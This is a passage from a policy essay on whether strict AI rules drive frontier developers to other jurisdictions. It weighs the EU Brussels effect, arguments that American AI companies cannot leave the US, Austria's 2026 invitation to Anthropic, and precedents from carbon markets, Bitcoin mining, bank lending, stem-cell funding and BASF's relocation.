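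The cost of following a rule only in Europe depends on what the rule requires. A company can show Europeans a notice that they are talking to a chatbot and leave it out everywhere else at almost no cost. If a rule affects how the company trains the model, a second version may need a second training run. Safety tests can carry over to other countries even more easily, because a company that tests a model for the Commission has also tested it for Americans who use the same model. A duty to report incidents to Brussels does not carry over in this way.

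The best data on whether there is a Brussels effect in AI come from the Thomson Reuters Foundation, which examined the disclosures of 2,973 companies. Hajdari reports in *How the EU AI Act is reshaping company rules* that 47 percent of the companies that cited the Act are headquartered outside the EU. The foundation called the effect visible but "not yet broad-based".

Only 13 percent of the companies had any formal framework for governing AI, and 53 percent of those cited the Act. Multiplying the percentages gives about 96 non-European companies (3 percent of the sample), roughly 34 of them American. Hajdari also writes that these companies have no legal obligation to follow the Act, but the same article later explains that the Act binds foreign companies whose AI people use in the EU. Many of the 96 may therefore be describing a law that applies to them. Mentioning the Act in a disclosure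 also doesn't necessarily mean that a company has changed anything for its customers outside the EU.

There is also evidence against the Brussels Effect. The Brussels Times' *Is the EU AI Act reviving the Brussels Effect?* reports that some companies have responded to EU rules by redesigning only their EU services or making separate European versions. Chinese developers are less likely than American ones to spread EU rules because, as Siegmann and Anderljung observed in 2022, the dominant Chinese technology companies mostly didn't operate abroad, and those that did tended to have separate products already.

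Other governments can also copy EU law, which would leave developers fewer places to go, but few have done so. *Burying the Brussels Effect*, from the Washington think tank CEPA, found that Peru had passed laws resembling the Act and that similar drafts in Canada and Brazil had stalled. Norway was adopting the Act itself. South Korea borrowed some of the EU's vocabulary but set its maximum fine at about €21,000. Britain, Japan, Singapore, Australia and Switzerland chose lighter approaches. A developer that gave up its European customers would therefore have plenty of laxer places to work, but little reason to move its staff there.

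### Whether an American developer could leave America

Most frontier developers are American, so the most important relocation is a departure from the United States. *Frontier AI companies probably can't leave the US*, by the AI safety research group Redwood Research, argues that the president could stop such a departure and probably would. The scenario is a company that wants to escape the US government's reach altogether, perhaps because of strict federal safety rules. It would have to move its chips, employees, money and intellectual property.

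The first obstacle to leaving is export control. Advanced AI chips fall under the Export Administration Regulations, and the president can change which items the regulations cover without asking Congress. A company is exporting its chips even if it ships them to its own building abroad.

If the company left its chips behind, the president could use the International Emergency Economic Powers Act. This law allows the president to freeze assets and block transactions in which a foreign party has an interest, in response to an "unusual and extraordinary threat" from abroad. A relocating company would almost certainly need to deal with foreign banks, landlords or suppliers. Redwood Research thinks the government could use the law to block transfers of money, equipment and model weights (the trained parameters), and that violators could go to prison.

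This is probably the weakest legal step. The law requires a foreign threat, and an American company leaving to avoid an American safety rule would be an unusual one. The law also exempts "informational materials", which was one reason federal judges blocked President Trump's orders against TikTok in 2020. A developer could argue that model weights are information too. A court might well disagree, and the export controls on chips would remain either way.

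The company couldn't leave secretly either. Hundreds or thousands of employees would have to know about the plan. Smugglers often move AI chips in batches of a few thousand, but a frontier developer would need to move millions. Any bank, shipping company or cloud provider that helped would also be breaking the law.

The company also could not easily abandon everything and start again abroad. Microsoft, Amazon and Google, which supply most of the computing power, have almost all their AI data centres in the United States. The US government could press chip manufacturers not to sell to the company by threatening their access to American equipment and software. Major international banks would refuse to serve it for fear of losing their American business, so it would have trouble even paying salaries. If it took its model weights illegally, the sudden appearance of a very capable model without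 a long training run would reveal what it had done.

The last step in the argument depends on whether the US government would have the political will to stop a developer from leaving. The White House called AI dominance a "national security imperative" in July 2025, and both parties in Congress have supported restrictions on chip sales. The administration has since been more lenient about selling chips abroad, but Redwood Research replies that chip exports bring profits and jobs to American companies, while a developer's departure would bring the country very little.

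In June 2026, the Commerce Department used export powers to order Anthropic to cut off foreigners' access to its two most advanced models. This makes the claim about political will more convincing, since an administration that restricts access to a model seems unlikely to let the whole company leave.

### Slower and smaller ways of leaving

Redwood Research compares the departure of a frontier company to Lockheed Martin announcing a move to Canada. It would be front-page news, and the president would have to act. A company that instead hired its new researchers in London and rented its next data centre in Norway would give politicians much less to react to.

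They answer that gradual moves would also provoke the government, and that the company would still struggle to free itself from American banks and cloud providers. The first claim is rather speculative. Their evidence that the government cares where companies keep their chips is a Biden administration rule that made companies keep at least half their computing power in the United States, but the government has since rescinded it. The second claim is stronger, because a company can spend years moving staff and still depend on Microsoft's data centres.

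However, a developer may be able to avoid a safety rule without escaping the reach of the US government, which Redwood Research set out to show is impossible. Suppose Congress required a safety test for every large training run on American soil. An American developer could avoid the test by training in a rented data centre in Saudi Arabia, while keeping its headquarters, its bank and most of its staff in San Francisco. Congress could close this gap by applying the rule to any model that a company develops or sells in the United States, wherever the company trains it.

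The US would find it harder to punish a developer for leaving if the developer moved to a friendly country. It has previously used secondary sanctions to force European companies to comply with its sanctions on Iran, and threats to make allies enforce chip controls against China. In both cases the US was trying to keep something from an adversary. Punishing a company for moving to Vienna or London would be a bigger step, though Redwood Research suggests the government could limit the diplomatic damage by prosecuting the company's leaders and cutting off particular services.

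The argument also assumes that the government wants to keep the company under its control. A president who disliked a safety law that Congress had passed might sympathise with a developer that wanted to leave to escape it. But the president could help more easily by enforcing the law weakly than by letting the developer leave, and weak enforcement would give the developer less reason to go.

These obstacles don't apply to a company that moves from California to Texas, which needs no export licence or foreign bank. They also don't apply to a European start-up that moves to America, since the American government would probably welcome it. The argument covers only relocation, not substitution or loss of lead. If American developers can't leave, a strict American rule would hold all of them back at once, which makes it more important to know how quickly their foreign rivals would close the gap.

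### Austria's invitation

In June 2026 Austria tried to attract a frontier developer to the EU, where the rules are stricter. Anthropic had responded to the Commerce Department's order by switching off the two models for everyone outside the United States, because it couldn't sort the users of a shared cloud service by nationality. Alexander Pröll, Austria's state secretary for digitalisation, then wrote to the European Commission. Reuters' *Austria urges Europe to host Anthropic following US curbs on AI access* reports that he proposed to "jointly explore the strategic establishment and participation of Anthropic" in the EU, and offered legal certainty, market access and capital.

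Pröll presented European rules as an attraction. He wrote in the letter that Anthropic puts safety before speed and would be "set free" in Europe rather than constrained, The Decoder reported. This reverses the usual argument that regulation drives companies away. A company that would take most of the required precautions anyway loses little under a strict but predictable law, and may prefer that to a government that can withdraw the company's products from foreign customers overnight.

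The Next Web's *Austria asks the EU to consider giving Anthropic a home in Europe* (2026) noted that Pröll's letter didn't say whether he wanted a subsidiary, an arrangement to store data in Europe, an equity stake or something looser. The Decoder thought a move was unrealistic, partly because the Trump administration might retaliate and partly because Anthropic is patriotic.

Toma (2026), in *You Can't Regulate Your Way to AI Sovereignty*, accepts that legal stability has become an advantage for Europe but doubts it is enough. The United States controls about three-quarters of the world's frontier computing power, and American companies supply about 70 percent of Europe's cloud market. If Anthropic moved its headquarters to Vienna, Washington could still restrict its access to chips or cloud services. The American government lifted the restrictions within weeks, and Anthropic stayed in San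 Francisco. Austria's invitation shows that a government can advertise strict rules to a frontier developer, but it doesn't show that a developer will move to get them.

### What happened after the threats

The best-known threat to leave came from OpenAI's Sam Altman in May 2023, while the European Parliament was still working on the AI Act. He told reporters in London that OpenAI would try to follow the law but would "cease operating" in Europe if it couldn't. He added that there were technical limits to what was possible (Fox Business, *OpenAI CEO Altman backtracks after threatening to exit Europe over overregulation concerns*). *OpenAI Could Quit Europe Over New AI Rules, CEO Altman Warns* (Perrigo, 2023) reported the remark on 24 May. Two days later, *OpenAI CEO rolls back threat to quit Europe over regulation* (DW, 2023) reported that Altman said OpenAI had "no plans to leave".

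Altman threatened to withdraw OpenAI from the European market, not to relocate it, since it was already an American company. He said it would leave only if the law proved impossible to follow. Legislators couldn't have changed the draft in the two days before he reversed himself, so a concession can't explain the reversal. The final Act included duties for general-purpose models, and OpenAI stayed in Europe. Hajdari lists OpenAI, Microsoft, Google and xAI among the American companies that have aligned with parts of the EU's code of practice for these models to keep their access to the European market.

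In California the dispute was over SB 1047, a 2024 bill by State Senator Scott Wiener that would have required developers of the most expensive models to take precautions against catastrophic harm. OpenAI warned in August 2024 that the bill would lead engineers and entrepreneurs to leave the state. Wiener replied that this made no sense, because the bill would cover any developer doing business in California, wherever it was located. His argument holds for developers that want Californian customers, just as moving to Dubai doesn't free a developer from European rules if it wants European customers. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September, so neither claim was tested.

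A year later Newsom signed a milder law, SB 53, which took effect in January 2026. It requires frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million to publish how they manage catastrophic risks. Developers must also report serious safety incidents to the state. Anthropic endorsed the bill before it passed and published a compliance framework before it took effect. OpenAI and Anthropic kept their headquarters in San Francisco.

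The developers' decision to stay is weak evidence about what a stricter law would do. The maximum penalty under SB 53 is $1 million per violation, which is at most 0.2 percent of annual revenue for a company in the "large" category. Much of what the law requires was already common practice among leading developers. A company had little to gain by leaving California, and it would still have had to comply to do business there.

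New York's RAISE Act has been even less of a test, because its duties do not begin until January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025, after agreeing with legislators to bring it closer to California's law. Opponents in the industry spent money on politics instead of moving. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, helped finance Leading the Future, a political group that campaigned against the act's sponsor, Alex Bores, when he ran for Congress.

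## Evidence from polluting industries, Bitcoin mining and banking

Economists were debating whether factories move to avoid pollution rules long before anyone asked the same about AI developers. The pollution haven effect is the modest claim that strict rules make a country's dirty goods more expensive, so the country makes slightly fewer of them and imports slightly more. The pollution haven hypothesis is the stronger claim that when trade becomes cheaper, dirty industries gather in the countries with the weakest rules. Research has mostly confirmed the effect but has found no clear support for the hypothesis.

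Both results can be true because complying with pollution rules is only one of a company's many costs. A steelmaker also needs a port, reliable power, skilled workers and a lot of capital, and a country with strict rules may offer better access to all of these.

### How much American trade moved

Levinson and Taylor (2008), in *Unmasking the Pollution Haven Effect*, tested the modest claim on American trade with Mexico and Canada from 1977 to 1986, when American pollution rules changed sharply. They compared changes in pollution control costs with changes in net imports (imports minus exports) across about 130 manufacturing industries. Net imports rose most in the industries whose costs had risen most.

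They argue that this simple comparison understates the effect. Suppose the dirtiest factories in an industry close and their customers buy from Mexico instead. Imports rise, but the remaining factories are cleaner, so the industry's average pollution costs fall. The rule then appears to cost the industry little, even though it forced factories to close. Research on AI could understate the effect in the same way, because a survey of developers who stayed under a safety law would miss those who left because of it.

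To get around the problem, Levinson and Taylor predicted each industry's pollution costs from its location within the United States. An industry concentrated in states with rising incomes or many other polluters tends to face different rules for reasons unrelated to its foreign competitors. With this correction, a 1 percent rise in pollution costs increased net imports by about 0.4 percent from Mexico and 0.6 percent from Canada, compared with 0.2 and 0.4 percent without it. The location data failed one standard statistical test of their suitability for this purpose, so the size of the corrected effect is less certain than its direction.

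Higher pollution costs raised the average industry's annual net imports by $14 million from Mexico and $79 million from Canada, according to the corrected estimates. These increases are about a tenth of the growth in trade over the period, which Levinson and Taylor consider economically significant. But they equal only 0.6 percent of the $15.6 billion of goods the average industry shipped each year.

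The 20 industries whose costs rose most lost more. Using the lower, uncorrected estimates, Levinson and Taylor put their extra net imports at $37 million a year from Mexico and $302 million from Canada. The total is about 1.6 percent of what these industries shipped, a real but small loss of business. Levinson and Taylor warn, however, that an estimate based on average industries may not fit extreme ones.

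Later research fits this pattern. Dechezleprêtre and Sato (2017), in *The impacts of environmental regulations on competitiveness*, reviewed studies of trade, jobs, productivity and the location of plants. They found that environmental rules can do short-term harm in all four areas, particularly in a small group of industries that pollute heavily or use a lot of energy, but that the harm is small compared with general trends in production. The rules also encourage clean innovation, but the benefits don't seem large enough to cover the costs to the regulated companies, which is more evidence against the strong version of Porter's hypothesis.

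### Europe's carbon market

Since 2005, the EU Emissions Trading System has required power stations and large factories to hold a permit for each tonne of carbon dioxide they emit. The total number of permits is capped, and companies can trade them. Most of the world had no such scheme, so economists worried about carbon leakage, in which emissions fall in Europe and rise elsewhere as a result.

Models that forecast the effects of emissions trading systems predict a fair amount of carbon leakage. Chen, Di Gregorio and Paavola (2026), in *Carbon leakage in emissions trading systems*, reviewed 25 modelling studies of systems around the world and found an average leakage rate of 27 percent, with estimates ranging from about −8 to 90 percent. A negative rate means that emissions elsewhere also fell.

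Economists who later studied what companies had actually done found smaller effects. Chen and colleagues pooled these studies and found no statistically significant effect on international trade or on the movement of emissions within companies.

*Searching for carbon leaks in multinational companies* (Dechezleprêtre, Gennaioli and colleagues, 2021) is one of the most direct tests. It covers 1,122 multinationals from 2007 to 2014, 261 of which were subject to the European scheme. These companies already had operations in several regions, so they could have shifted production more easily than most. If they had, the European share of their emissions would have fallen faster than at unregulated multinationals. It didn't, and the study rules out a leakage rate above 14 percent. The regulated companies even cut their emissions outside Europe.

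This rate is measured in tonnes of carbon dioxide rather than tonnes of steel, so it already accounts for dirtier plants abroad. In the risk formula's terms, it combines how much work moves with how harmful that work is in its new location. A count of AI training runs that moved abroad would show only how much work moved.

The study only tracks emissions within each company, so it would miss a European steelmaker losing orders to an Indian one. Research on trade covers that kind of substitution and mostly finds none, although Chen and colleagues mention one recent study that found a small amount of leakage.

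Part of the explanation is that European governments gave generous numbers of free permits to the industries most likely to leave during the years that most of this research covers. Dechezleprêtre and colleagues conclude only that modest differences in carbon prices don't cause leakage, so their result isn't evidence that a very expensive AI rule would be harmless.

Companies also found ways to comply without shrinking. *Does pricing carbon mitigate climate change?* found that regulated manufacturers cut their emissions by 14 to 16 percent, with no detectable fall in economic activity and no sign of outsourcing. Its explanation is that companies paid once for energy-saving equipment, which then lowered their running costs. An AI developer that builds a set of safety tests also pays much of the cost once, but the tests won't reduce its energy costs.

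### New plants are easier to move than old ones

The evidence of leakage is strongest for investment. A company rarely dismantles a working steel mill, but it can build the next one elsewhere. Chen and colleagues pooled studies of Europe and of pilot schemes in China, and found a significant shift of investment away from areas with carbon markets.

Koch and Basse Mama (2019), in *Does the EU Emissions Trading System induce investment leakage?*, found that the scheme's average effect on German multinationals' investment outside the EU was close to zero, though the estimate was imprecise. A small group of companies that needed less heavy equipment did increase their investment outside the EU, by 52 percent (plus or minus 47 percentage points). These companies were neither large emitters nor in the energy-intensive industries the scheme targeted. Koch told Clean Energy Wire that the effect was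 particularly small in energy-intensive industries because their high capital costs make relocating expensive.

AI may have a similar split. A ten-person company that rents computing power by the hour can register in another country within weeks, but it isn't training a frontier model. A developer with billions of dollars invested in data centres matters more for safety and is harder to move.

However, the German companies under the scheme increased their number of affiliates outside the EU by 28 percent, give or take 24 percentage points. Koch and Basse Mama suggest that the companies were preparing to move more work out of the EU later. A study that ends a few years after a rule begins can miss such a slow departure.

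Later studies differ on whether that departure happened. *The pollution haven effect and investment leakage* (2022) found that both investment and emissions leaked out during the stricter phase of the European scheme, from 2013 to 2020. D'Arcangelo and Galeotti's *Environmental policy and investment location* (2025) found that energy-intensive companies are more likely to invest outside the scheme, although Chen and colleagues describe the overall effect in an earlier version of this research as small. However, *What impact does European climate policy have on German foreign direct investment?* (2024), from Germany's central bank, the Bundesbank, found no significant evidence that German companies had increasingly relocated production to countries with weaker climate policies.

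*Carbon Leakage to Developing Countries* (Känzig, Marenz and Olbert, 2024) is the most serious challenge to the finding that little leaked. It covers more than 1,500 multinationals with almost 16,000 African subsidiaries from 2010 to 2019. When a company's exposure to European carbon prices rose by one standard deviation, a typical-sized difference between companies, emissions around its African sites rose by more than 2 percent. The rise was larger in African countries with weaker environmental policies. The companies also cut investment in Europe while their worldwide investment stayed about the same, as one would expect if they were moving work out of Europe.

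The two percent rise is measured against the African sites' own emissions, so it is not a leakage rate and could replace either a small or a large part of the European cut. Känzig and colleagues also estimated emissions from maps of the area around each site, which may have included emissions from neighbouring sources. But their criticism of the earlier research is fair, since Dechezleprêtre and colleagues relied on large companies' self-reported data. The safest reading is that leakage happens in particular companies and places, but has not been large enough to show up reliably in the totals.

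The carbon price is a poor guide to where leakage happens. Chen and colleagues found that China's pilot schemes pushed investment into other areas even though the carbon price averaged only about $5 a tonne. Such a low price may have been enough because moving a project to the next Chinese province is much easier than moving it out of Europe.

The number of countries that join a scheme has a clearer effect on leakage. In one model that Chen and colleagues discuss, the leakage caused by companies losing business to foreign competitors falls from 28 to 3 percent if China joins Europe's efforts. Frontier AI development is more concentrated than heavy industry, so an agreement between two or three governments could cover most of it, if they were willing to make one.

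### Why some companies moved their emissions out of California

California began its own carbon market in 2013. Bartram, Hou and Kim (2021), in *Real Effects of Climate Policy*, compared 2,806 industrial plants belonging to 511 listed companies in the three years before the market began with the same plants in the three years after. They separated companies that had trouble raising money from those that didn't, using measures such as size, credit ratings and dividends from several years before the scheme.

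The companies short of money cut emissions at their Californian plants by 33 percent relative to plants in other states. At their plants elsewhere, emissions rose by 29 percent relative to plants owned by companies with no presence in California. Companies with easy access to money made no detectable change in either place.

These percentages can imply a leakage rate above 100 percent. For example, a company might emit 100 units in California and 200 in other states. If it cuts 33 units in California and adds 58 in the other states, its total rises from 300 to 325 and its leakage rate is 176 percent. Bartram and colleagues estimate that total emissions from the companies they studied rose by as much as 21 percent. They attribute this to cheaper production in the other states, which led companies that moved work there to expand it as well.

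The richer companies stayed, even though they had more plants to choose from, because a company that can borrow freely already runs every plant that makes a profit. If its Californian refinery still makes money after paying for permits, the company has no reason to run it less, and its refineries in Texas are already busy. A company that can't borrow has to choose between plants, so a modest new cost in California can change which one it favours. These companies also had more idle capacity, and they mostly shifted work to similar plants with spare room.

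A company therefore shifts work only if it is short of money and has somewhere suitable to put the work. For a typical company of this kind, the permits cost about $20 million, or 4 percent of its interest payments. That cost was enough to make companies move production between existing plants, but might not have been enough to make them build new ones.

The result rests on only 70 companies that had plants both in California and elsewhere, roughly half of which were short of money. Still, it is some of the best evidence for the displacement argument, and it is a reason to look at AI developers' finances and spare capacity as well as their complaints. A developer with unused chips in another jurisdiction could respond to a local training rule within months. A developer whose chips are all in use would have to delay another project or find more chips.

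### Electricity that crosses a state line

Power companies can avoid a local carbon price by substituting imported electricity, without relocating any plants. In the north-eastern United States, a group of states runs a carbon market that covers only power plants. Electricity from a neighbouring state without a carbon price works just as well and can be delivered over existing power lines.

The studies that Chen and colleagues reviewed found that utilities in the regulated states bought more power from outside those states, mainly from nearby gas plants. Gas plants outside the scheme replaced some of the output of coal plants inside it. Burning gas emits less carbon dioxide than burning coal, so this switch could lower total emissions even though some generation had moved outside the regulated area. Coal generation outside the scheme also rose slightly, which would tend to raise emissions.

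So the displacement argument can fail at its fourth step, that the work goes to somebody more careless, even when the first three hold. A supplier outside the rules may be cleaner than the one it replaces.

### China's ban on Bitcoin mining

Bitcoin miners run specialised computers that compete to solve a numerical puzzle, and the winner earns new coins. Mining is the closest precedent for moving AI hardware because it also depends on chips and cheap electricity, and because a government suddenly shut it down. China had more mining than any other country until the authorities banned it in May and June 2021.

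Researchers at Cambridge use location data from groups of miners to estimate each country's share of Bitcoin mining's computing power. The last figure in the table comes from another index, so it is only roughly comparable.

| Date | China's share of Bitcoin mining |
|---|---|
| September 2019 | 75.5% |
| April 2021 | 46% |
| July and August 2021 | 0% |
| September 2021 | 22.3% |
| January 2022 | 21.1% |
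| October 2025 | 14% |

China's share of the global Bitcoin hashrate fell by almost 30 percentage points in the year and a half before the ban, based on the first two figures, which appear in CryptoNewz's *China's Global Bitcoin Hashrate Was On Decline Before Crackdown*. Rauchs (2021) also stressed in *New data reveals timeline of China's bitcoin mining exodus* that the decline began before the crackdown. The share fell by another 25 points between April 2021 and January 2022. Crediting the ban with the whole decline from 2019 to 2022 therefore overstates its effect by a factor of about two.

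The ban worked very quickly. Worldwide mining fell by 38 percent, then recovered by 20 percent in July and August, according to Cambridge figures reported by Citi Newsroom. If the 20 percent is measured from the low point, mining fell to 62 percent of its earlier level and rose again to about 74 percent, so about a third of the lost computing power came back within two months. *Geographic shift* (Rauchs, 2021) reported that by the end of August the United States had the largest share, followed by Kazakhstan and Russia.

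By January 2022 the American share of Bitcoin mining was 37.8 percent and Kazakhstan's was 13.2 percent, according to Cambridge Judge Business School's *Bitcoin mining new data reveal a surprising resurgence*. Total mining power had reached a record by that spring. The American share has changed little since. Philpot (2026), in *Global Hashrate Heatmap Update*, put it at 37.5 percent in the first quarter of 2026, with Russia second at 16.4 percent.

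The zero for China is almost certainly wrong, because no industry rebuilds a fifth of the world's capacity in a month. The South China Morning Post's *China may have massive underground bitcoin mining operations despite ban last year* reported that miners had probably used foreign internet connections to hide their location until they thought it was safe to reveal it. Some of the equipment that seemed to restart overseas in the summer of 2021 may therefore never have left China. Four years later, miners were still using cheap power there despite the ban, and China had climbed back to third place in bitcoin mining, according to LexisNexis' *Bitcoin mining in China rebounds, defying 2021 ban*.

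The move's effect on pollution depended on which miners went where. Nearly 90 percent of Chinese mining had taken place in four provinces. Sichuan and Yunnan have abundant hydropower, while Xinjiang and Inner Mongolia burn a lot of coal. Mining a coin polluted more after a miner moved from Sichuan to Kazakhstan, where most electricity comes from coal, and less after a move from Xinjiang to a Canadian province with hydropower. A ban that drives away both clean and dirty producers can therefore raise or lower the average harm, even if every machine is put back to work elsewhere.

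### Why a frontier developer is harder to move than a miner

Part of the speed came from Bitcoin's software, which issues new coins on a fixed schedule regardless of how many computers take part. When Chinese miners switched off their machines, the remaining miners could expect to earn more coins with no extra effort, and had a reason to buy the idle equipment. Few industries reward companies so automatically for replacing a competitor that leaves. If an AI developer cancels a training run, its rivals may win some of its customers, but only if their own models are good enough.

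Mining hardware is also easier to move than frontier training hardware. Each mining machine can work alone with a power supply and an ordinary internet connection, so a miner can unplug a few hundred, put them in a shipping container and restart them in another warehouse. Frontier training needs many thousands of chips connected by fast networks, in buildings with specialised cooling and large power connections. The developer also needs researchers who can run the system, and export controls restrict where the most advanced chips can go.

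Miners have a further advantage because nobody asks where a coin came from. A government that bans mining can't punish miners abroad by barring them from selling coins to the network. The EU can punish AI developers abroad in a similar way, because the duties it imposes depend on where a developer sells its model.

Running a trained model resembles Bitcoin mining more than training one does, because it needs fewer chips per copy and an operator can spread the copies over many sites. The Bitcoin ban is therefore a better warning about rules on who may run a model than about rules on who may train one at the frontier. The miners' return to China also shows that a rule can drive an activity into hiding instead of out of the country, and official figures may then make the rule look successful.

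### Borrowers who leave the banks

Bank rules usually apply to particular kinds of company, not to all lending. Under a capital requirement, a bank must fund part of its business with shareholders' money, which can absorb losses, instead of deposits and other debt. This makes the bank safer but can make its loans more expensive. A borrower who dislikes the new terms can look for a lender the requirement doesn't cover, often in the same city.

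Sometimes that lender is another bank. A foreign bank can operate in Britain through a subsidiary or a branch. A subsidiary is a British company and has to meet British capital requirements. A branch is legally part of the foreign parent, whose home regulator oversees its capital. If British regulators raise the requirement, the subsidiary has to comply, but the branch can carry on lending as before.

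The alternative may also be a lender that isn't a bank, such as an investment fund or a mortgage company that takes no deposits. People often call these lenders shadow banks, although most of what they do is legal and open. In 2013 American regulators issued guidance telling banks to be more careful with leveraged loans, which go to companies already heavily in debt. The guidance covered only the banks they supervised, so a private fund could still make the same loan.

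Such a switch may still leave banks with some of the risk, because shadow banks often borrow from them. If a bank turns down a risky company and then lends to a fund that finances it, the fund's investors take the first losses, but the bank can still lose money if enough of the fund's loans fail. A regulator who counted only the bank's direct loans to risky companies would overestimate how much the risk had fallen.

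AI laws set similar thresholds for companies, based on revenue in California and training computation in the EU. Customers can therefore switch to a less regulated developer without going abroad. Chen and colleagues cite two models of carbon markets with such thresholds, both of which predict that production will shift to smaller, dirtier companies that the scheme exempts.

But lending is a useful comparison for AI only to the extent that exempt models are good substitutes for regulated ones. A borrower can use money from a fund just as it would use money from a bank, whereas a smaller AI model may not do the same job as a frontier one. A company that only wants to summarise emails can switch easily, but a laboratory that needs the most capable model has few alternatives, and a well-placed regulatory threshold would cover all of them.

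The table sets the cases side by side, with the features that make frontier AI more or less likely to follow each of them.

| Case | What moved, and how far | How fast | To whom | Comparison with frontier AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| American manufacturing, 1977–86 | Extra net imports worth 0.6% of the average industry's shipments | Over a decade | Factories in Mexico and Canada | Also has high fixed costs, but its product crosses borders more easily |
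| European carbon market | Little existing production; some new investment | Over several years | Mainly companies' own foreign affiliates | Also has high fixed costs, so new sites are easier to move than old ones |
| Californian carbon market | Emissions of companies short of money: down 33% in California, up 29% elsewhere | Within three years | Their own plants in other states | Similar only if a developer has spare chips elsewhere |
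| North-eastern power plants | Some electricity generation | As soon as buyers switched | Mainly gas plants in nearby states | Customers can also switch supplier over a network, but models are less alike than electricity |
| Bitcoin mining | China's recorded share fell from 46% to 21%, with a brief zero | Within months | Miners in the United States, Kazakhstan and Russia | Also needs chips and power, but has few producers, tightly controlled chips and hardware that is harder to move |
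| Bank lending | Loans that regulated banks make dearer or refuse | As soon as a borrower finds another lender | Foreign branches and shadow banks | Thresholds also exempt some suppliers, but few can match a frontier model |

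## Evidence from research restrictions, privacy law and age checks online

AI developers depend on knowledge, money and internet users. These move more easily than factories and mining machines, which have to be shipped or rebuilt.

### American limits on stem-cell funding

In 1998 the biologist James Thomson and his colleagues isolated human embryonic stem cells, which can develop into any type of cell in the body. Scientists had to destroy embryos to obtain them. In August 2001 President George W. Bush restricted federal funding for the research. Scientists could spend federal money on cell lines that already existed, but not on creating or studying new ones. They could still create and study new lines with private, state or local money, as long as they kept that work physically separate from their federally funded work.

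Furman, Murray and Stern (2012), in *Growing Stem Cells*, estimated how much the US government's new limits on human embryonic stem cell research reduced American work in the field. They took 16 early papers in the field and counted the later papers that cited them, separating American authors from foreign ones. For comparison, they did the same with RNA interference, a way of switching off genes. American scientists had pioneered both fields in 1998, but the government had placed no new limits on RNA interference.

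Suppose American stem-cell papers grow by 20 percent while foreign ones double. The American total is then 60 percent of what it would have been at the foreign rate. If the same figure for RNA interference is 90 percent, the shortfall linked to the policy is a third, because 60 is two-thirds of 90. Furman and colleagues decided against using other stem-cell research as their main comparison, because scientists who couldn't get money for human embryonic cells could switch to mouse or adult cells, which would have changed the comparison group too.

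They found that American research fell 35 to 40 percent short of the expected level. The shortfall was 59 percent in 2002 and 2003 but 29 percent from 2004 to 2007, and by 2007 it was no longer statistically significant. It had already reached 51 percent in 2001, although Bush didn't announce the policy until August. Some of the shortfall may therefore have come from uncertainty after the 2000 election, when the new administration put grant applications on hold.

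Scientists at the top 25 American universities recovered almost completely, while those elsewhere recovered only partly. Rich universities could replace the federal money. The Harvard Stem Cell Institute, for example, was founded in 2004 and had about $50 million in donor support by 2006. American scientists who worked with foreign partners also did better. Their output fell in 2001, but the policy had no detectable effect on it after that. A co-author abroad could work with the newer cells, so an American scientist could benefit from another country's rules without emigrating.

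Vakili, McGahan and colleagues (2015), in *Progress in Human Embryonic Stem Cell Research in the United States*, counted 1,847 papers published up to 2010 and found no significant effect on the American total. This conflicts with the earlier result less than it seems to, because scientists worldwide published only 42 papers in the field's first five years, and even a large shortfall then barely affects the decade's total. The two teams do disagree about the recovery. Vakili and colleagues credit much of it to state governments, which began funding the research in 2005, but Furman and colleagues found that it began in 2004, when hardly any state money had arrived.

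### Countries that banned the research

Some countries went further than the United States and made much of this research illegal. Vakili and colleagues sorted countries into those with "constrained" policies, such as Germany, Japan, France and Italy, and those with "flexible" policies, such as Britain, Israel, China and Singapore. The table shows each group's share of the world's papers.

| Countries | Human embryonic stem cells | Other stem cells | RNA interference |
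|---|---|---|---|
| United States (limits on federal funding) | 34% | 29% | 34% |
| 10 constrained countries | 11% | 28% | 25% |
| 34 flexible countries | 54% | 43% | 37% |

The United States did about as well in the restricted field as in the other two, while the constrained countries had less than half the share expected from their other research. This isn't a before-and-after comparison, and public attitudes that would have discouraged the research even without a law may explain some of the gap. But the comparison suggests that a ban holds research back far more than a limit on one source of funding.

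The flexible countries' share could have grown without any research moving to them. If the world produces 100 papers, 25 of them come from countries that then ban the work. If 15 of those 25 are never written, the other countries' share rises from 75 to 88 percent without their publishing any more papers. Better evidence comes from interviews in China, India and Brazil that Vakili and colleagues cite. Several interviewees described the field as strategic to enter because countries such as the United States were reluctant to pursue it. Neither study measured how carefully the laboratories that gained were run.

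Frontier AI developers rely mainly on private money, so a condition on government grants would hardly affect them. A licence for training runs would be more like the laws in the constrained countries, because a developer couldn't avoid it by changing investors.

### Why BASF moved its plant biotechnology business

In January 2012 the chemical company BASF announced it would move the headquarters of its plant biotechnology business from Limburgerhof, Germany, to North Carolina. It also stopped developing genetically modified crops meant only for European farms. This is one of the better precedents for what opponents of AI rules fear, because it was a real relocation by a large company that depends on research.

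BASF mainly blamed public opinion for its decision to move its GM division out of Europe. Its announcement, reproduced by the campaign group GM Watch in *BASF moves GM division out of Europe* (2012), cites "a lack of acceptance for this technology" among European consumers, farmers and politicians. Peter Eckes, the head of the business, also mentioned "regulatory conditions", according to ISAAA's *BASF European Operations to Move to U.S* (2012). Protesters had been destroying field trials, and Chemistry World's *German chemical giant moves its transgenic plant operations from Europe* reported that the EU had authorised only two genetically modified crops for cultivation. A year later, BASF (2013) stopped seeking European approval for three potato varieties, citing regulatory uncertainty and threats to destroy its fields.

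It is hard to say how much of this the law caused. Approvals were slow partly because politicians opposed the crops, and politicians opposed them partly because voters did. A lighter approval process might not have kept BASF's headquarters in Germany if supermarkets and farmers still didn't want the crops.

The move was also smaller than it sounds. BASF planned to cut 78 positions and transfer 123 to other sites, leaving Europe with 140 fewer. If all the cuts fell in Europe, only about 62 of those 140 jobs moved to other continents, a leakage rate of about 44 percent, and the other 61 transferred jobs stayed in Europe. BASF said it would strengthen its laboratories in Ghent and Berlin because of the research institutes and universities there, although nearby farmers would probably never grow the crops.

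BASF could keep doing research in Europe because the obstacles mostly concerned growing crops there. But it moved its headquarters closer to its remaining customers, and an AI developer might do the same if a law effectively closed the European market. The AI Act doesn't do that, and a developer can serve American customers from Paris much more easily than a seed company can test maize for Iowa in Germany.

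BASF kept its new headquarters, but its plant biotechnology business shrank. BASF (2016) announced that it would cut about 350 of its roughly 700 plant biotechnology research jobs, including 180 in Europe and 140 in North America. It was dropping projects that were technically very difficult, a problem American regulators could not ease. These announcements do not show that BASF worked less carefully in North Carolina than it had in Germany.

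### Privacy law and American investors

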